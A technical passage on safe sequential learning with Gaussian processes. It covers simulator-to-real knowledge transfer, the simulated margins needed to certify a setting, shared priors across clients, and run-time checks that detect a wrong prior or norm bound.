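A simulator can run unsafe settings, so its data can extend past the safety limit. In *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024) use one joint GP to model a source task, such as a simulator, and the real target task. Factorising one matrix for all the data would be slow, so they compute the source part once in advance and keep it fixed.

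The joint model can certify safe regions that are not connected to the seed. Li and colleagues prove that single-task methods cannot find such regions, and in their experiments the transfer method explored several of them.

Suppose that the simulated and real margins each have prior variance 1 and that their correlation at any given setting is r. If the simulator gives a margin of s at some setting, the real margin there has mean r·s and standard deviation √(1 − r²), even if the nearest real trial is far away. The learner certifies the setting if r·s is at least β√(1 − r²).

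| Correlation r | Simulated margin needed, β = 2 | Simulated margin needed, β = 6.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Scores in the one-gain example reached 1.8, so with the valid multiplier, only a simulator with a correlation well above 0.95 would help. This calculation does not involve the number of inputs, so a very accurate simulator can certify distant settings even in a high-dimensional domain.

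However, the learner has to estimate r. If ten independent pairs of simulated and real scores have a correlation of 0.95, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. At r = 0.80, the simulated margin needed with β = 2 is 1.5, more than twice the 0.66 needed at r = 0.95. The ten real scores also come from near the seed, but the joint GP assumes that the simulator is equally good everywhere. A simulator that leaves out a resonance may match the machine well at low gains but poorly at high ones.

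Several owners of similar machines can also share a prior without running the same task. In *Privacy-Aware Collaborative and Distributed Bayesian Optimization* (2026), clients share a meta-learned set of K candidate priors, and each client averages over the resulting models in its own optimisation runs. A safe learner should not average, because a few overconfident candidates could outweigh a cautious one that is right. It could instead run a trial only if all K candidates certify it. The certificate would then hold if at least one candidate is valid, but the safe set would be smaller.

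### Detecting a bad prior during the run

A wrong norm bound does more damage with a physics model than without one. In the one-gain example with B = 0.3, the learner could try any gain with a predicted score of at least 0.3. If the model predicts 0.4 at a = 3.4 but is too high by 0.5 there, the true score is −0.1, and the learner could pick this unsafe gain for its first trial. With a zero-mean GP and B = 3, it would still have been limited to gains between 1.8 and 2.2 after one trial.

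Each measurement allows a simple check. If the noise never exceeds a limit E, a correct model and a correct B imply

|y − h(x)| ≤ B + E.

A score outside this range proves that one of the assumptions is wrong. The check is useful only if the learner approaches distant settings gradually, even though the certificate would let it jump there. If the model's error grows steadily from 0 at a = 2.0 to 0.5 at a = 3.4 and E is 0.05, the check detects the problem at about a = 3.0, where the model would probably still predict a positive margin. The check does not catch an error that appears suddenly between two trials.

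Tonini and colleagues recommend regularly checking how often the GP's intervals contain new measurements. They also multiply σ by a factor fitted to held-out data, and recompute that factor only between runs. Coverage checks quickly detect a model that is wrong everywhere. If the 95% intervals contain only 37% of the values, as in the first rounds of their test, the chance that five measurements in a row all fall inside is less than 1%. But if the model is this bad only at the edge of the safe set and the system spends 5% of its time there, overall coverage is still 92%. Telling this apart from 95% takes about 400 measurements, and by then the system has been at the edge about 20 times, with bounds that are usually wrong there.

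An engineer can prepare for a failed check by keeping a second, more cautious certificate, such as the one with B = 3 and no physics model. If a score is inconsistent with the physics model, the learner withdraws every certificate that relied on that model and applies the cautious one to all the data collected so far.
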